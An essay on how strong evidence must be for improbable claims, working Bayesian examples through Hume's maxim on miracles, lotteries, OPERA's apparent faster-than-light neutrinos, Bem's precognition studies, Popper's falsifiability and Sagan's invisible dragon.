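A lottery shows why Price was right. Suppose that a lottery has a million tickets, and that a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the wrong numbers. A woman who finds her own number in the paper can be 99% sure that she has won. The chance that she won and the paper printed her number correctly is 0.99 in a million, while the chance that she lost and the paper printed her number by mistake is only 0.01 in a million. By Hume's maxim she should not believe the report, because the chance of a mistake is one in 100 and her chance of winning was one in a million. But that comparison counts every possible mistake, and almost none of them would have printed her number.

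Now suppose a ticket holder has no newspaper to show and just says he won. Assume that the winner always says so, and that one loser in 10,000 falsely says the same. A million ticket holders would include one winner and about 100 liars, so the chance that he is telling the truth is about 1%. Losers lie a hundred times less often than the newspaper makes mistakes, yet his word is far weaker evidence, because everyone who lies about winning tells the same lie, while the newspaper's mistakes are spread over a million numbers.

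Laplace worked out similar cases in a chapter that Earman also reprints. A witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that number 79 has been drawn from an urn holding a thousand numbers. If he has no reason to prefer one wrong number to another, the announcement is 90% likely to be true. But suppose he gains something if people believe 79 was drawn, so he picks 79 one time in nine when he lies. The probability then falls to 7.5%. He is wrong equally often in both cases, so a listener who knew only his error rate could not tell which figure to use.

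Price did not see this problem. He thought that if a witness is wrong one time in ten and has no wish to deceive, any event he reports is 90% likely to have happened, however improbable it was beforehand. In one of his examples, a person takes a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one, and a witness says that it was black. But the only mistake the witness can make about a white ball is to call it black. In a thousand draws, he would correctly report about 9 black balls and mistake about 99 white balls for black, so his report of a black ball is true about one time in 12.

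### Counting false reports of the same event

Millican shows what goes wrong with Hume's maxim by imagining a daily prize draw with four possible outcomes. Outcome A is the most common, and B, C and D are each 100 times rarer than the one before. A newspaper reports the result correctly 97% of the time and prints each of the three wrong outcomes 1% of the time. In 1,010,101 draws, the reports would come out roughly like this:

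| Outcome | Times it happens | True reports of it | False reports of it | Chance that a report of it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 970,000 | 101 | 99.99% |
| B | 10,000 | 9,700 | 10,001 | 49.2% |
| C | 100 | 97 | 10,100 | 0.95% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 10,101 | under 0.01% |

Hume was right that the same newspaper deserves less belief when it reports a rarer event, but his maxim demands too low an error rate. Outcome B happens about 1% of the time, so the maxim requires an error rate below 1% for a report of B to be credible. In fact, an error rate of 3% is almost low enough, because only a third of the errors on A days produce a report of B. The maxim's limit is too low by a factor of three because there are three ways to be wrong. In a lottery with a million tickets, there are 999,999 ways to be wrong, so the limit is too low by that factor.

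Millican therefore revises the maxim. Testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that particular event would be even less probable than the event itself. This follows from comparing the two ways in which the report could have arisen. The report is probably true only if

**P(event) × P(report, if it happened) > P(no event) × P(report, if it did not happen)**

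A report makes an event more likely than not only if the probability that the event happened and was reported is greater than the probability that it didn't happen but was reported anyway. The first probability can be no larger than the probability of the event. When the event is rare, the probability that it didn't happen is close to 1, so the chance of a false report has to be smaller than roughly the chance of the event.

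In April 1967, as Millican recalls, the BBC reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. The revised maxim explains why listeners were right to believe the report. Even if one radio report in 20 contained a mistake, a mistaken report would hardly ever name that horse and describe that accident.

Besides an insider's general honesty, an outsider therefore needs some idea of how often people in the insider's position would make this particular claim if it were false. Mistakes may be more likely in one direction than the other. Millican remarks that a person looking over a misty Scottish loch at twilight is more likely to take a floating log for a monster than a monster for a log. In the second half of his essay, Hume discussed why people produce false miracle stories. They enjoy surprise and wonder,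 they like passing on exciting tales, and some will lie for a holy cause. Millican thinks this half is stronger than the half containing the maxim, because it concerns how often people would report a miracle that had not happened.

A witness's error rate is often hard to estimate because the answer depends on which group an outsider puts the witness in. Earman accepts that religious enthusiasts in general may often be wrong about miracles, but he asks the reader to imagine witnesses who believe that faith should not depend on miracles and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record. Their error rate might be quite low.

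Nick Cammarata's account of jhana resembles the ticket holder's claim more than the newspaper's report. Meditators who have read the same descriptions of bliss would tend to exaggerate in the same direction, so false reports would resemble true ones. But great bliss during meditation is not obviously a one-in-a-million event, so the claim may not need very strong evidence.

### Whether Hume's rule would block discovery

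Earman makes a more serious charge against Hume. Hume said that uniform experience amounts to a "proof", and that a proof leaves no room for doubt. Earman takes this to mean that people who have seen enough cases of a law of nature and no exceptions should give the law a probability of 1. An exception would then have a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever show that the law was wrong.

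Scientists give some probability to events that no one has observed. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and have never confirmed that one decayed, but they still pay for experiments that look for decay. If they gave proton decay a probability of zero, the experiments would be a waste of money.

Hume's example of an Indian prince raises the same difficulty. The prince had never known a cold climate and refused to believe travellers who told him about frost. Hume said that the prince "reasoned justly", although the travellers were right. Critics asked why testimony should be able to convince the prince about ice but nobody about a resurrection. Hume answered that the prince had no experience of water in Muscovy in winter, so ice was not contrary to his experience, only different from it. Earman replies that all reasoning from experience goes from observed cases to unobserved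 ones. He adds that if human beings first lived in the hot climate of Africa, all human experience was once against ice.

Millican defends Hume from the charge of giving laws of nature a probability of 1. In a letter of 1761, Hume wrote that there are degrees of proof and that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one, which would make no sense if every proof gave certainty. Earman quotes the passage in his book but argues that it seriously weakens Hume's position. If the proof against a miracle is not certain, miracles differ from other surprising events only in degree, and Hume can no longer rule them out in principle.

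Millican's reading of Hume seems the better one, since Earman has to set aside what Hume said about weighing one proof against another. Earman is also right about the consequences, but that doesn't refute the principle that stranger claims need stronger evidence. Someone can accept the principle without believing that there are claims about the world that no evidence could establish.

A rule that goes back to Bayes, Price and Laplace avoids giving a probability of zero to something that has never happened. If an event has occurred on every one of n occasions, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will occur next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood the causes of day and night should be far more confident. Ordinary testimony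 can outweigh odds of nearly two million to one. The newspaper's report in the lottery with a million tickets, for example, had a likelihood ratio of about 99 million.

The prince's mistake is easy to make about inner states. A person who has never meditated has felt many ordinary moods, none of them like jhana. But he has hardly any experience of what long training in meditation does to a mind, so his surprise at Cammarata's report is weak evidence against it, just as the prince's experience of warm rivers was weak evidence about rivers in Muscovy.

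### Ordinary evidence for extraordinary events

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig thinks that Sagan's maxim is false. In a reply to a reader on his website, he mentions hearing on the news that somebody in South Carolina had won a Powerball jackpot of over a billion dollars. The odds against that person winning were about 320 million to one, but Craig believed it from an ordinary news report, without extraordinary evidence. He says the evidence only has to be sufficiently more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

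The reader, who signed as Mauro, had already given the Bayesian answer. He took "extraordinary evidence" to mean evidence that is very improbable if the claim is false, which is what it takes to overcome a very low prior. Craig replies that this makes the maxim true by definition. He accuses sceptics of misleading people about miracles by switching to another meaning, in which the evidence must be unusual or enormous in quantity.

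Craig is right that the evidence need not look impressive, since news reports are ordinary. But a news report almost never names a given person as the winner when that person did not win, so the report is extraordinary in the sense that matters. The maxim is useful even if it follows from Bayes' rule, because people like Fred forget it. The Powerball case does little to help someone defend a miracle. A newsroom that got the winner wrong would almost never name that particular person, but people who tell false stories about miracles often tell similar ones, such as a cure or a return from the dead.

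Some claims only sound extraordinary. *Carl Sagan was wrong*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas, gives the example of Julius Caesar's last breath. The molecules of that breath have long since mixed evenly into the atmosphere, and each lungful of air holds about one of them, so everyone alive inhales some every minute. Textbook chemistry and some arithmetic are enough to show this, without new evidence. The article treats this as a counterexample to Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the claim is no longer improbable once someone has done the arithmetic. The strength of evidence a claim needs depends on its probability given everything the listener knows, not on how odd it sounds.

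In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark Xu argues that very strong evidence is common. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu. When he tells a stranger his name, the stranger would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on his driving licence. The stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu have gone from 1:1,000,000 to 20:1, so the introduction has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Xu says that a Wikipedia page naming a country's capital and a person saying "I can juggle" are also very strong evidence.

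The size of the number is easy to explain, though some commenters on the post suspected a trick. Suppose one introduction in 20 were false, and the false names people gave were as varied as real ones. The chance that somebody with another name would say "Mark Xu" would then be one in 20 multiplied by one in a million, or one in 20 million. The introduction is strong evidence for the same reason that the newspaper's lottery report is.

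A stranger's word would be much weaker evidence for some other names. One commenter wrote that he would be suspicious if the stranger had said "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Few people have either name, but a joker or an impostor is far more likely to choose the famous one. The same commenter imagined waking up on a bus, where any exact arrangement of passengers is very improbable but a glance is normally enough to establish it. If the passengers all looked like dead American presidents, though, he would have reason to doubt his eyes. He borrowed a distinction between unlikely claims and "fishy" ones from the philosopher William MacAskill. A claim is fishy if something other than its truth would readily produce the same evidence.

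Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that such evidence can only make people so sure. If one person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, looking at licences could never make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a person's name. The first check raises the probability of a name from one in a million to very high, but further checks of the same kind add almost nothing. Reports of inner states reach this limit early. Asking Cammarata ten times whether jhana was blissful gives hardly more information than asking him once, because any exaggeration or error of memory would affect all ten answers.

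### Who decides how strange a claim is

Two people can agree on the likelihood ratio of a report and still disagree about the claim, because they began with different priors. Some Bayesians accept this, since they require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Pigliucci and Boudry think this view makes the burden of proof a matter of personal opinion. They imagine a ufologist whose prior for alien visits has risen with each reported sighting, until he thinks any unexplained light in the sky is more likely to be a spaceship than not.

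Pigliucci and Boudry's remedy is to take priors from the consensus of scientific experts, which makes alien visits exceedingly improbable. They exclude ufologists from that consensus because ufologists are not "already inside the established club".

Letting only accepted experts judge how improbable a claim is looks circular. Scientists do not accept ufologists as experts partly because they find ufologists' claims so improbable, so a low prior excludes the people who would have argued for a higher one. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that they are not endorsing whatever a community happens to believe, because the theory of knowledge sets standards and does not merely describe opinion. But they do not say which standard the accepted experts have met.

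Astronomers predict eclipses to the second and land spacecraft on other planets, and anyone can check these successes without holding any opinion about UFOs. The physics behind them also bears on how hard it would be to travel between stars. Ufologists have no comparable record. Such a record gives outsiders a non-circular reason to trust experts, but only on questions that the experts' tested knowledge bears on. Neuroscientists also have a record of tested results, but it contains little about how good a state of mind can feel. Buddhist teachers have more experience of jhana than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check that experience.

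In discussing miracles, Millican notes that a Christian must agree with Hume that the dead stay dead, because otherwise the resurrection of Jesus would not be a sign of anything. They disagree about whether God once made an exception, and counting ordinary deaths cannot settle that. Millican thinks a sceptic has a better argument in the lack of any good evidence for supernatural intervention in general. He also gives an example of evidence that could change a reasonable sceptic's mind. If people in every inhabited land had seen the stars move to spell out a New Testament verse in Greek, and ships had later brought their separate reports to England, those reports could establish a miracle.

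Disagreement over priors also matters less as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose one person gives a claim prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and another gives it 1 to 1,000,000. A report with a likelihood ratio of 100 will convince neither of them, and one with a ratio of 100 million should convince both. Only evidence between these strengths could convince one but not the other. Strong enough evidence can bring any two people to agree unless one of them starts with a probability of 0 or 1. Pigliucci and Boudry warn sceptics against both extremes. They thought in 2013 that there might be enough evidence of a limited effect of acupuncture for a sceptic to reconsider rejecting it outright, while still doubting the theory behind it.

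### Forecasts of catastrophe

People still use the maxim in current disputes. In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applied it to members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He listed three of their claims that he thinks most observers find extraordinary. The first two are that humanity now faces a very high risk of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, and that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude. The third is a set of very ambitious forecasts of growth in artificial intelligence and the world economy. In his view, showing that such things are possible or offering a few suggestive considerations is not enough.

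Thorstad's post concentrates on two other examples, in which the evidence is easier to judge. The economist Robin Hanson had written that people have reported more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940, that about 5% are hard to explain, and that at least a thousand of these are dramatic. Hanson thought that mistakes could account for only a modest share of these cases, and that hoaxes would need a huge conspiracy. He therefore gave substantial weight to the possibility that some were secret devices made by groups on earth or beyond it. Thorstad objects that Hanson gave no argument against the usual explanation, which is that people were mistaken. The objection is a good one, because we should expect a few thousand puzzling cases among 100,000 reports whether or not anybody is visiting the earth. The existence of these cases therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

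Thorstad also criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, for claiming that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky's evidence was that output had been falling before the bank changed course in 2013, and that the economy then grew by 2.3%. Thorstad cites Matthew Barnett's reply that output had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession, and that the trend did not visibly change. Scott Sumner, the economics blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, believed the new policy had helped but thought "trillions" was excessive. The growth was weak evidence because an economy can easily grow by 2% in a year for other reasons.

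The argument is harder to apply to existential risk. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if most observers think it is, which makes the prior a matter of majority opinion. Opinion about AI has changed a good deal since 2023, so a prior taken from that year's majority would already be out of date. Someone who forecasts catastrophe could also say that past centuries are a poor guide to technologies that did not exist in them, just as experience of warm rivers was a poor guide to Muscovy. This reply would show that the prior should not be tiny, but it would not supply evidence that the risk is high, which Thorstad is right to ask for. Whether even a small risk would justify precautions is a separate question, which depends on how burdensome they would be.

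### Physicists' standards and the neutrinos that seemed too fast

Particle physicists measure the strength of a result by how many standard deviations, or sigmas, the data lie from what they would expect if there were no new effect. If there is no new effect, chance will produce a result of at least 3 sigma about once in 740 tries, and one of at least 5 sigma about once in 3.5 million. By convention, physicists announce a discovery only at 5 sigma, partly because many results at 3 or 4 sigma have disappeared when they collected more data.

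The physicist Louis Lyons argued in *Discovering the significance of 5 sigma* (2013) that the threshold for claiming a discovery should depend on how surprising and how important the result would be, in how many places physicists had looked for it, and how much they had to worry about faults in the measurement. He suggested 3 sigma for the production of single top quarks, which the accepted theory predicted, and kept 5 for the Higgs boson. He proposed 7 for supersymmetry, a theory that adds a new family of particles, and more than 8 for neutrinos travelling faster than light. His list is an informal version of the rule that a lower prior needs a larger likelihood ratio.

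Lyons included neutrinos because of a result announced in September 2011. Physicists on the OPERA experiment had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, travelling from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector about 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result was at 6 sigma, and chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in a billion tries.

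Most physicists did not believe OPERA's apparent finding that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and the team itself asked others to help find a mistake. A century of experiments supported the rule that nothing travels faster than light. More direct evidence came from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the earth within hours of its light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's seemed to, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The comparison was inexact, because they had much less energy than the neutrinos from CERN.

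In early 2012 the team found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal, and that a clock had been running at slightly the wrong rate. After correcting for both faults, they found no measurable difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, also found that neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

The figure of one in a billion was correct, but it took account only of chance and of the errors the physicists had thought of. If one such measurement in 100 contains an unnoticed fault big enough to produce a false result like this one, the likelihood ratio cannot be much more than 100, however many sigmas the data show. The team repeated the measurement with the same equipment in the autumn of 2011, using much shorter pulses of neutrinos, and got almost the same answer because the cable was still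 loose. As with the forged driving licences, further checks of the same kind could not raise the ratio past its limit.

### Bem's experiments on precognition

In the same year the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, which seemed to show that people can sense the future. In one of them, students chose which of two curtains on a screen had a picture behind it, and a computer picked the picture's position at random only after they had chosen. When the picture was erotic, they chose correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

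The results of that experiment alone are only about 20 times as probable under the hypothesis that fits them best as they are under luck. That would be respectable evidence for a new finding about memory, but it is far too weak for an effect that runs backwards in time. However, eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. This practically rules out luck, so a sceptic had to suppose that something else was wrong, such as loose controls or selective analysis and reporting.

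Pigliucci and Boudry use Bem's published work on precognition to argue that experimental evidence is always partly testimony. Even when scientists publish all their data and describe their methods exactly, readers have to trust that they left nothing out and did what they said they did. Few people suspected Bem of fraud, but he was openly sympathetic to the paranormal, and Pigliucci and Boudry think this was a legitimate reason to suspect that he had overlooked some flaw in his work. They conclude that the burden of proof was still on believers in precognition after he had published.

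A researcher's sympathies affect the chance of a false positive, so they belong in the calculation. But sceptics have sympathies too, and a committed one may run a careless replication. The better test was whether other laboratories, with different people and habits, could get the same result. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French each repeated Bem's last experiment, in which students had seemed to remember words better if they practised them after the memory test. In 2012 they reported that none of the three attempts had found the effect.

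## Claims that no observation could count against

Bem's claim about precognition was testable, and it failed a test. Some claims cannot fail in this way because the people who hold them would keep them whatever anyone observed. Critics have called such claims meaningless, unscientific or not worth believing. These are different criticisms, and the last is the most useful to an outsider deciding what to believe.

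### Theories that fit every case

The charge that such claims are unscientific comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced it to 1919, when he was a student in Vienna and helped the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among working-class children. Popper once described a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority explain behaviour. Adler immediately explained the case by the theory, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would now presumably add this case to that experience.

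Karl Popper suspected that the thousand cases Alfred Adler cited were weak evidence for Adler's theory, because Adler had interpreted each case by the theory and then counted it as support. Popper could not think of any behaviour that Adler would have failed to explain. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child, since each may need to prove that he dares to do such a thing. Followers of Sigmund Freud could just as easily explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation.

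An observation could have counted against Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly farther from it than usual. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919, and astronomers compared their positions with those on photographs taken at night. If the stars had not shifted, the theory would have been wrong. The size of the shift also mattered because, as Popper noted, older physics could account for about half of it by assuming that light behaves like a stream of projectiles.

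Karl Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it, a property he called falsifiability. Astrologers avoid such conflicts by making predictions too vague to fail. Popper thought that Marxists had begun with testable predictions about the coming revolution and had reinterpreted the theory when these failed. He thought the theories of Freud and Adler, as the two men stated them, were untestable.

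### The gardener and the dragon

A claim that is reinterpreted after each failed test can lose most of its content. Flew's 1950 paper *Theology & Falsification* illustrates this with a story adapted from the philosopher John Wisdom. Two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds are growing. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electrified barbed-wire fence and patrol it with bloodhounds. Nobody cries out from a shock, the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener has no scent, makes no sound, feels no shocks and cannot be touched. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

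Flew was thinking of claims such as "God loves us as a father loves his children". In his example, a child is dying of throat cancer and his father is frantic to help, but God shows no obvious concern. The believer then says that God's love is not merely human, or that it is inscrutable. Flew thought a bold claim could die by "a thousand qualifications" in this way without the person who made it noticing. He asked believers what would have to happen to disprove God's love or God's existence.

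Carl Sagan told a similar story in "The Dragon In My Garage", a chapter of *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). A man says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor sees no dragon, the man explains that it is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says that it floats. The visitor then proposes detecting the fire with an infrared sensor and making the dragon visible with spray paint. The man replies that the fire gives off no heat and that the dragon has no body for paint to stick to. Sagan called such claims "veridically worthless", meaning that they are no guide to the truth, even if they inspire people.

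### Three different charges

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the strongest charge against untestable claims in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). Popper read him as saying that every genuine statement reduces to simple statements that observation could in principle establish or reject, and that anything else is nonsense. The Logical Positivists, including the philosophers and scientists of the Vienna Circle, took up this idea and told religious believers that sentences about God were not even false, because they were meaningless.

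Popper objected that the laws of physics would fail this test too, since no number of observations can establish a law for all places and times. Members of the Circle assumed he was proposing falsifiability as a better test of meaning, and he spent decades denying it. He pointed out that the denial of a meaningful statement must also be meaningful, but the denial of a falsifiable statement may not be falsifiable. For example, one white raven would refute "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens could refute its denial, "somewhere there is a raven that is not black".

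For Popper, an unfalsifiable theory is unscientific, but it can still be meaningful, important and even true. He accepted that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but denied that their patients provided evidence for their theories.

Flew was closer to the Positivists than he wished to be. He wanted to move the discussion at Oxford beyond their dispute with believers, so he looked at how a speaker treats a sentence once evidence against it appears. He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a person who denies nothing has asserted nothing. But someone who believes in the untouchable gardener denies the claim that nobody tends the clearing. Nobody could observe the difference between a clearing with this gardener and one with no gardener. To conclude that there is no difference, Flew has to assume, as the Positivists did, that somebody could observe every real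 difference.

The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to Flew that religious sentences express a general attitude to the world, which he called a *blik*, and are not statements. Flew had already remarked that people who understand their religion in a similar way are unlikely to be orthodox.

Sagan objects to believing the claim. He does ask what it could mean to say that the dragon exists, but he then advises the visitor to reject the claim tentatively and to look at any new evidence. If the sentence were meaningless, the visitor would have nothing to reject.

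### Why such a claim stays at its prior

Bayes' rule gives a reason for Sagan's advice. If every possible observation is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the claim's probability unchanged. The thousand cases in Adler's files would be no evidence for his theory if it fitted every possible child equally well.

If one possible observation would support a claim, another must count against it. Popper noticed that Freud's admirers explained disbelief in the theory as a symptom of repression, and an analyst could treat a patient in the same way. Suppose he tells a man that he resents his father, and takes agreement as confirmation and denial as repression, which he also counts as confirmation. Suppose that 80% of men who resent their fathers would agree, as would 50% of those who do not, because the analyst is persuasive. Agreement then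 has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. But 20% of the resentful men would deny it, compared with 50% of the others, so denial has a ratio of 0.4 and counts against the claim. For both answers to support the claim, resentful men would have to be more likely than other men to agree and also more likely to deny it. This is impossible because the probabilities of the two answers must add up to 100% in each group.

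On the probabilistic account, if no observation could count against a claim, none could count for it either. Popper would not have put it this way, since he thought that observations could refute a theory but never justify it. The probabilistic account is also more lenient than his because it doesn't require a conclusive refutation. An observation that is slightly less probable if the claim is true than if it is false lowers the claim's odds a little. For example, no number of black ravens would refute the claim that a white raven exists somewhere, but each black raven observed makes the claim slightly less probable.

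### What each excuse costs

The dragon owner's original claim was testable, because a visitor who looked into his garage would probably see a dragon if one lived there. He made the claim untestable by adding to it, and each addition made it less probable.

Suppose ten million people say they have a dragon in the garage and, very generously, 10,000 of them are right. Suppose also that one dragon in ten is invisible, one in five of the invisible ones floats, and one in five of those breathes fire without heat. A creature with all these traits probably isn't made of ordinary matter, so suppose half of the remaining dragons have no body. That leaves 20 dragons that no test would detect, and tests would also find nothing in the 9,990,000 garages without dragons.

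| Test | Excuse | Dragons that would escape notice | Chance that there is a dragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Looking | She is invisible | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flour on the floor | She floats | 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Infrared sensor | Her fire has no heat | 40 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Spray paint | She has no body | 20 | 1 in 500,000 |

The claim is now 500 times less probable than at the start, even though no test has refuted it and each of the owner's excuses fits what the visitor saw. The last excuse reduced the probability least, because that excuse was already likely given the others.

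Mentioning all four traits before the visitor arrived would not have helped him either. Only 20 of the ten million garages contained an invisible, floating, bodiless dragon with cold fire, so its probability was 1 in 500,000 from the beginning. The tests could not change that figure, because they would find nothing whether or not such a dragon was there. They only ruled out the more ordinary dragons, which had made up nearly all of the original 1 in 1,000.

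Pigliucci and Boudry argue that a theory is less probable at the outset the more kinds of thing its supporters assume, but that strong evidence can quickly make up for this. A complicated claim may therefore be worth believing, but only if its complications help explain something people have observed. The dragon's extra traits don't meet this condition, because they explain only why nobody has observed her.

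### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To make a prediction, they also need assumptions about their instruments, the conditions of the experiment and other parts of physics. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. When OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, most physicists correctly blamed the equipment and kept the theory of relativity.

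Laudan (1965), in *Grünbaum on “The Duhemian Argument”*, argued that anyone who says an experiment has refuted a hypothesis must prove that no change in the other assumptions would reconcile the hypothesis with the result. Critics can hardly ever prove this, so a scientist can logically keep looking for such a change. By this reasoning, the dragon's owner has broken no rule of logic.

Some people have concluded that a determined believer can always save any hypothesis. *The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) traces this idea to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in 1951 that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change enough of their other beliefs. Duhem was more cautious. He thought that a physicist might fail to find an assumption that would save a theory, and should then give up the whole theory without declaring every part of it false.

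Grünbaum's *The duhemian argument* objects that logic alone cannot guarantee a nontrivial saving assumption. A trivial one is always available, because a person can assume the awkward result itself, as if the owner had said, "There is a dragon, and your instruments will show nothing." Quine later agreed in a letter to Grünbaum that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial.

Duhem's point does not undermine the argument about excuses, since the argument never required a refutation. Believers can always add an assumption, but they cannot add it for nothing. The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to work out how far a failed prediction should lower the main claim. Let h be the probability of the main claim beforehand, and let a be the probability of the background assumption if the main claim is true. If the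 failed prediction rules out only the combination of the two, then

**new probability of the main claim = h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − h × a)**

For the dragon, h is 0.1% and a, the chance that a dragon would be visible, is 90%. The formula gives about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, as in the table.

The same formula can protect a good theory. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's law of gravitation implied. Suppose they were 99% sure of the law and 90% sure that no unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. The formula lowers the probability of the law only to about 91%, while it raises the probability of an unseen planet from 10% to more than 90%. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that such a planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found Neptune through a telescope.

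Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also departed from Newton's law, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. Newton's law was slightly wrong, and Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's orbit without another planet. Le Verrier's defense of Newton was still respectable because it gave astronomers a place to look, whereas the owner's excuses about the dragon left the visitor with nothing to check.

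Popper had drawn this line in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his earlier book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He admitted that people can save any theory by adding assumptions, and that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is testable, because that depends on what its supporters do when it is in trouble. He therefore proposed that scientists accept only additions that make a theory more testable. His example of a bad addition was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shrink as they move through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Popper said that this had no testable consequences, but he later accepted Grünbaum's demonstration that it did, which shows that critics can also be wrong about which assumptions are untestable.

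The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the probabilistic account leaves Duhem's problem unsolved, because it does not tell scientists which assumption to blame, although they regularly find out. The formula's result also depends on the figures people put into it. If the owner began with odds of 9,999 to 1 that his dragon existed, the four tests would divide them by 500 and leave him at about 20 to 1, still 95% sure.

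Scientists usually find the source of the error by testing the background assumptions separately. Darrell Rowbottom defends this answer in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), and the OPERA team did much the same when it checked its cables. These tests supply the figures that the formula needs. They are not possible for the dragon, because the owner's excuses are as hard to test as the dragon herself.

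### Claims that become testable, and claims that are true anyway

Popper thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. The theory that the moon causes the tides descends from the lore of astrologers, who held that the planets influence events on earth. Popper thought Galileo probably rejected the theory because it came from astrology. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the sun from its light.

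These cases are a good reason not to ridicule a claim because nobody can test it yet, but they don't show that anyone should have believed it earlier. A claim keeps its prior probability only while the available observations are equally probable whether it is true or false. Its probability can rise or fall once someone finds an observation that is more probable in one case than in the other. A person who said in 1835 that the sun contained iron was making a claim that was testable in principle, since he could have agreed that a chemist with a piece of the sun would settle it.

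A claim that no one could ever test may still be true. Bertrand Russell imagined in 1921 that the world had sprung into existence five minutes earlier, complete with people who remembered a past that never happened. No observation could count against this hypothesis or against its denial, yet one of the two must be true. Untestable claims therefore cannot all deserve zero credence, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.

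Being untestable does not in itself make a claim improbable. Observation cannot help, so the claim's probability depends entirely on its prior. Russell's five-minute world has a low prior for the same reason as the bodiless dragon. A world that began five minutes ago might have contained anything, and Russell had to add that it contained fossils, ruins and memories that all agreed about a past that never happened. It is harder to say what prior to give to the existence of God, and Flew's story does not settle it.

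### Claims that only the insider can test

The visitor in Sagan's dragon story wonders what convinced the owner. If the dragon is invisible and has no body, the owner cannot have seen or touched her either. He is not an insider, so his word has no more weight than that of a believer in the orbiting teapot.

Cammarata can answer the same question by saying that he felt the bliss. He could have meditated and felt nothing, which would have counted against his claim, although only he could have observed it. His report is also evidence for outsiders, unless he would have made it whatever he felt. If it is evidence, the argument that keeps the probability of the untouchable gardener at its prior does not apply to jhana.

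Some definitions of testability don't allow for this difference between insiders and outsiders. Under the philosopher Elliott Sober's criterion, people test a claim against a particular rival claim. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that if this criterion justifies one group in believing a claim, it justifies every group. Cammarata's readers would then be as entitled to his belief as he is.

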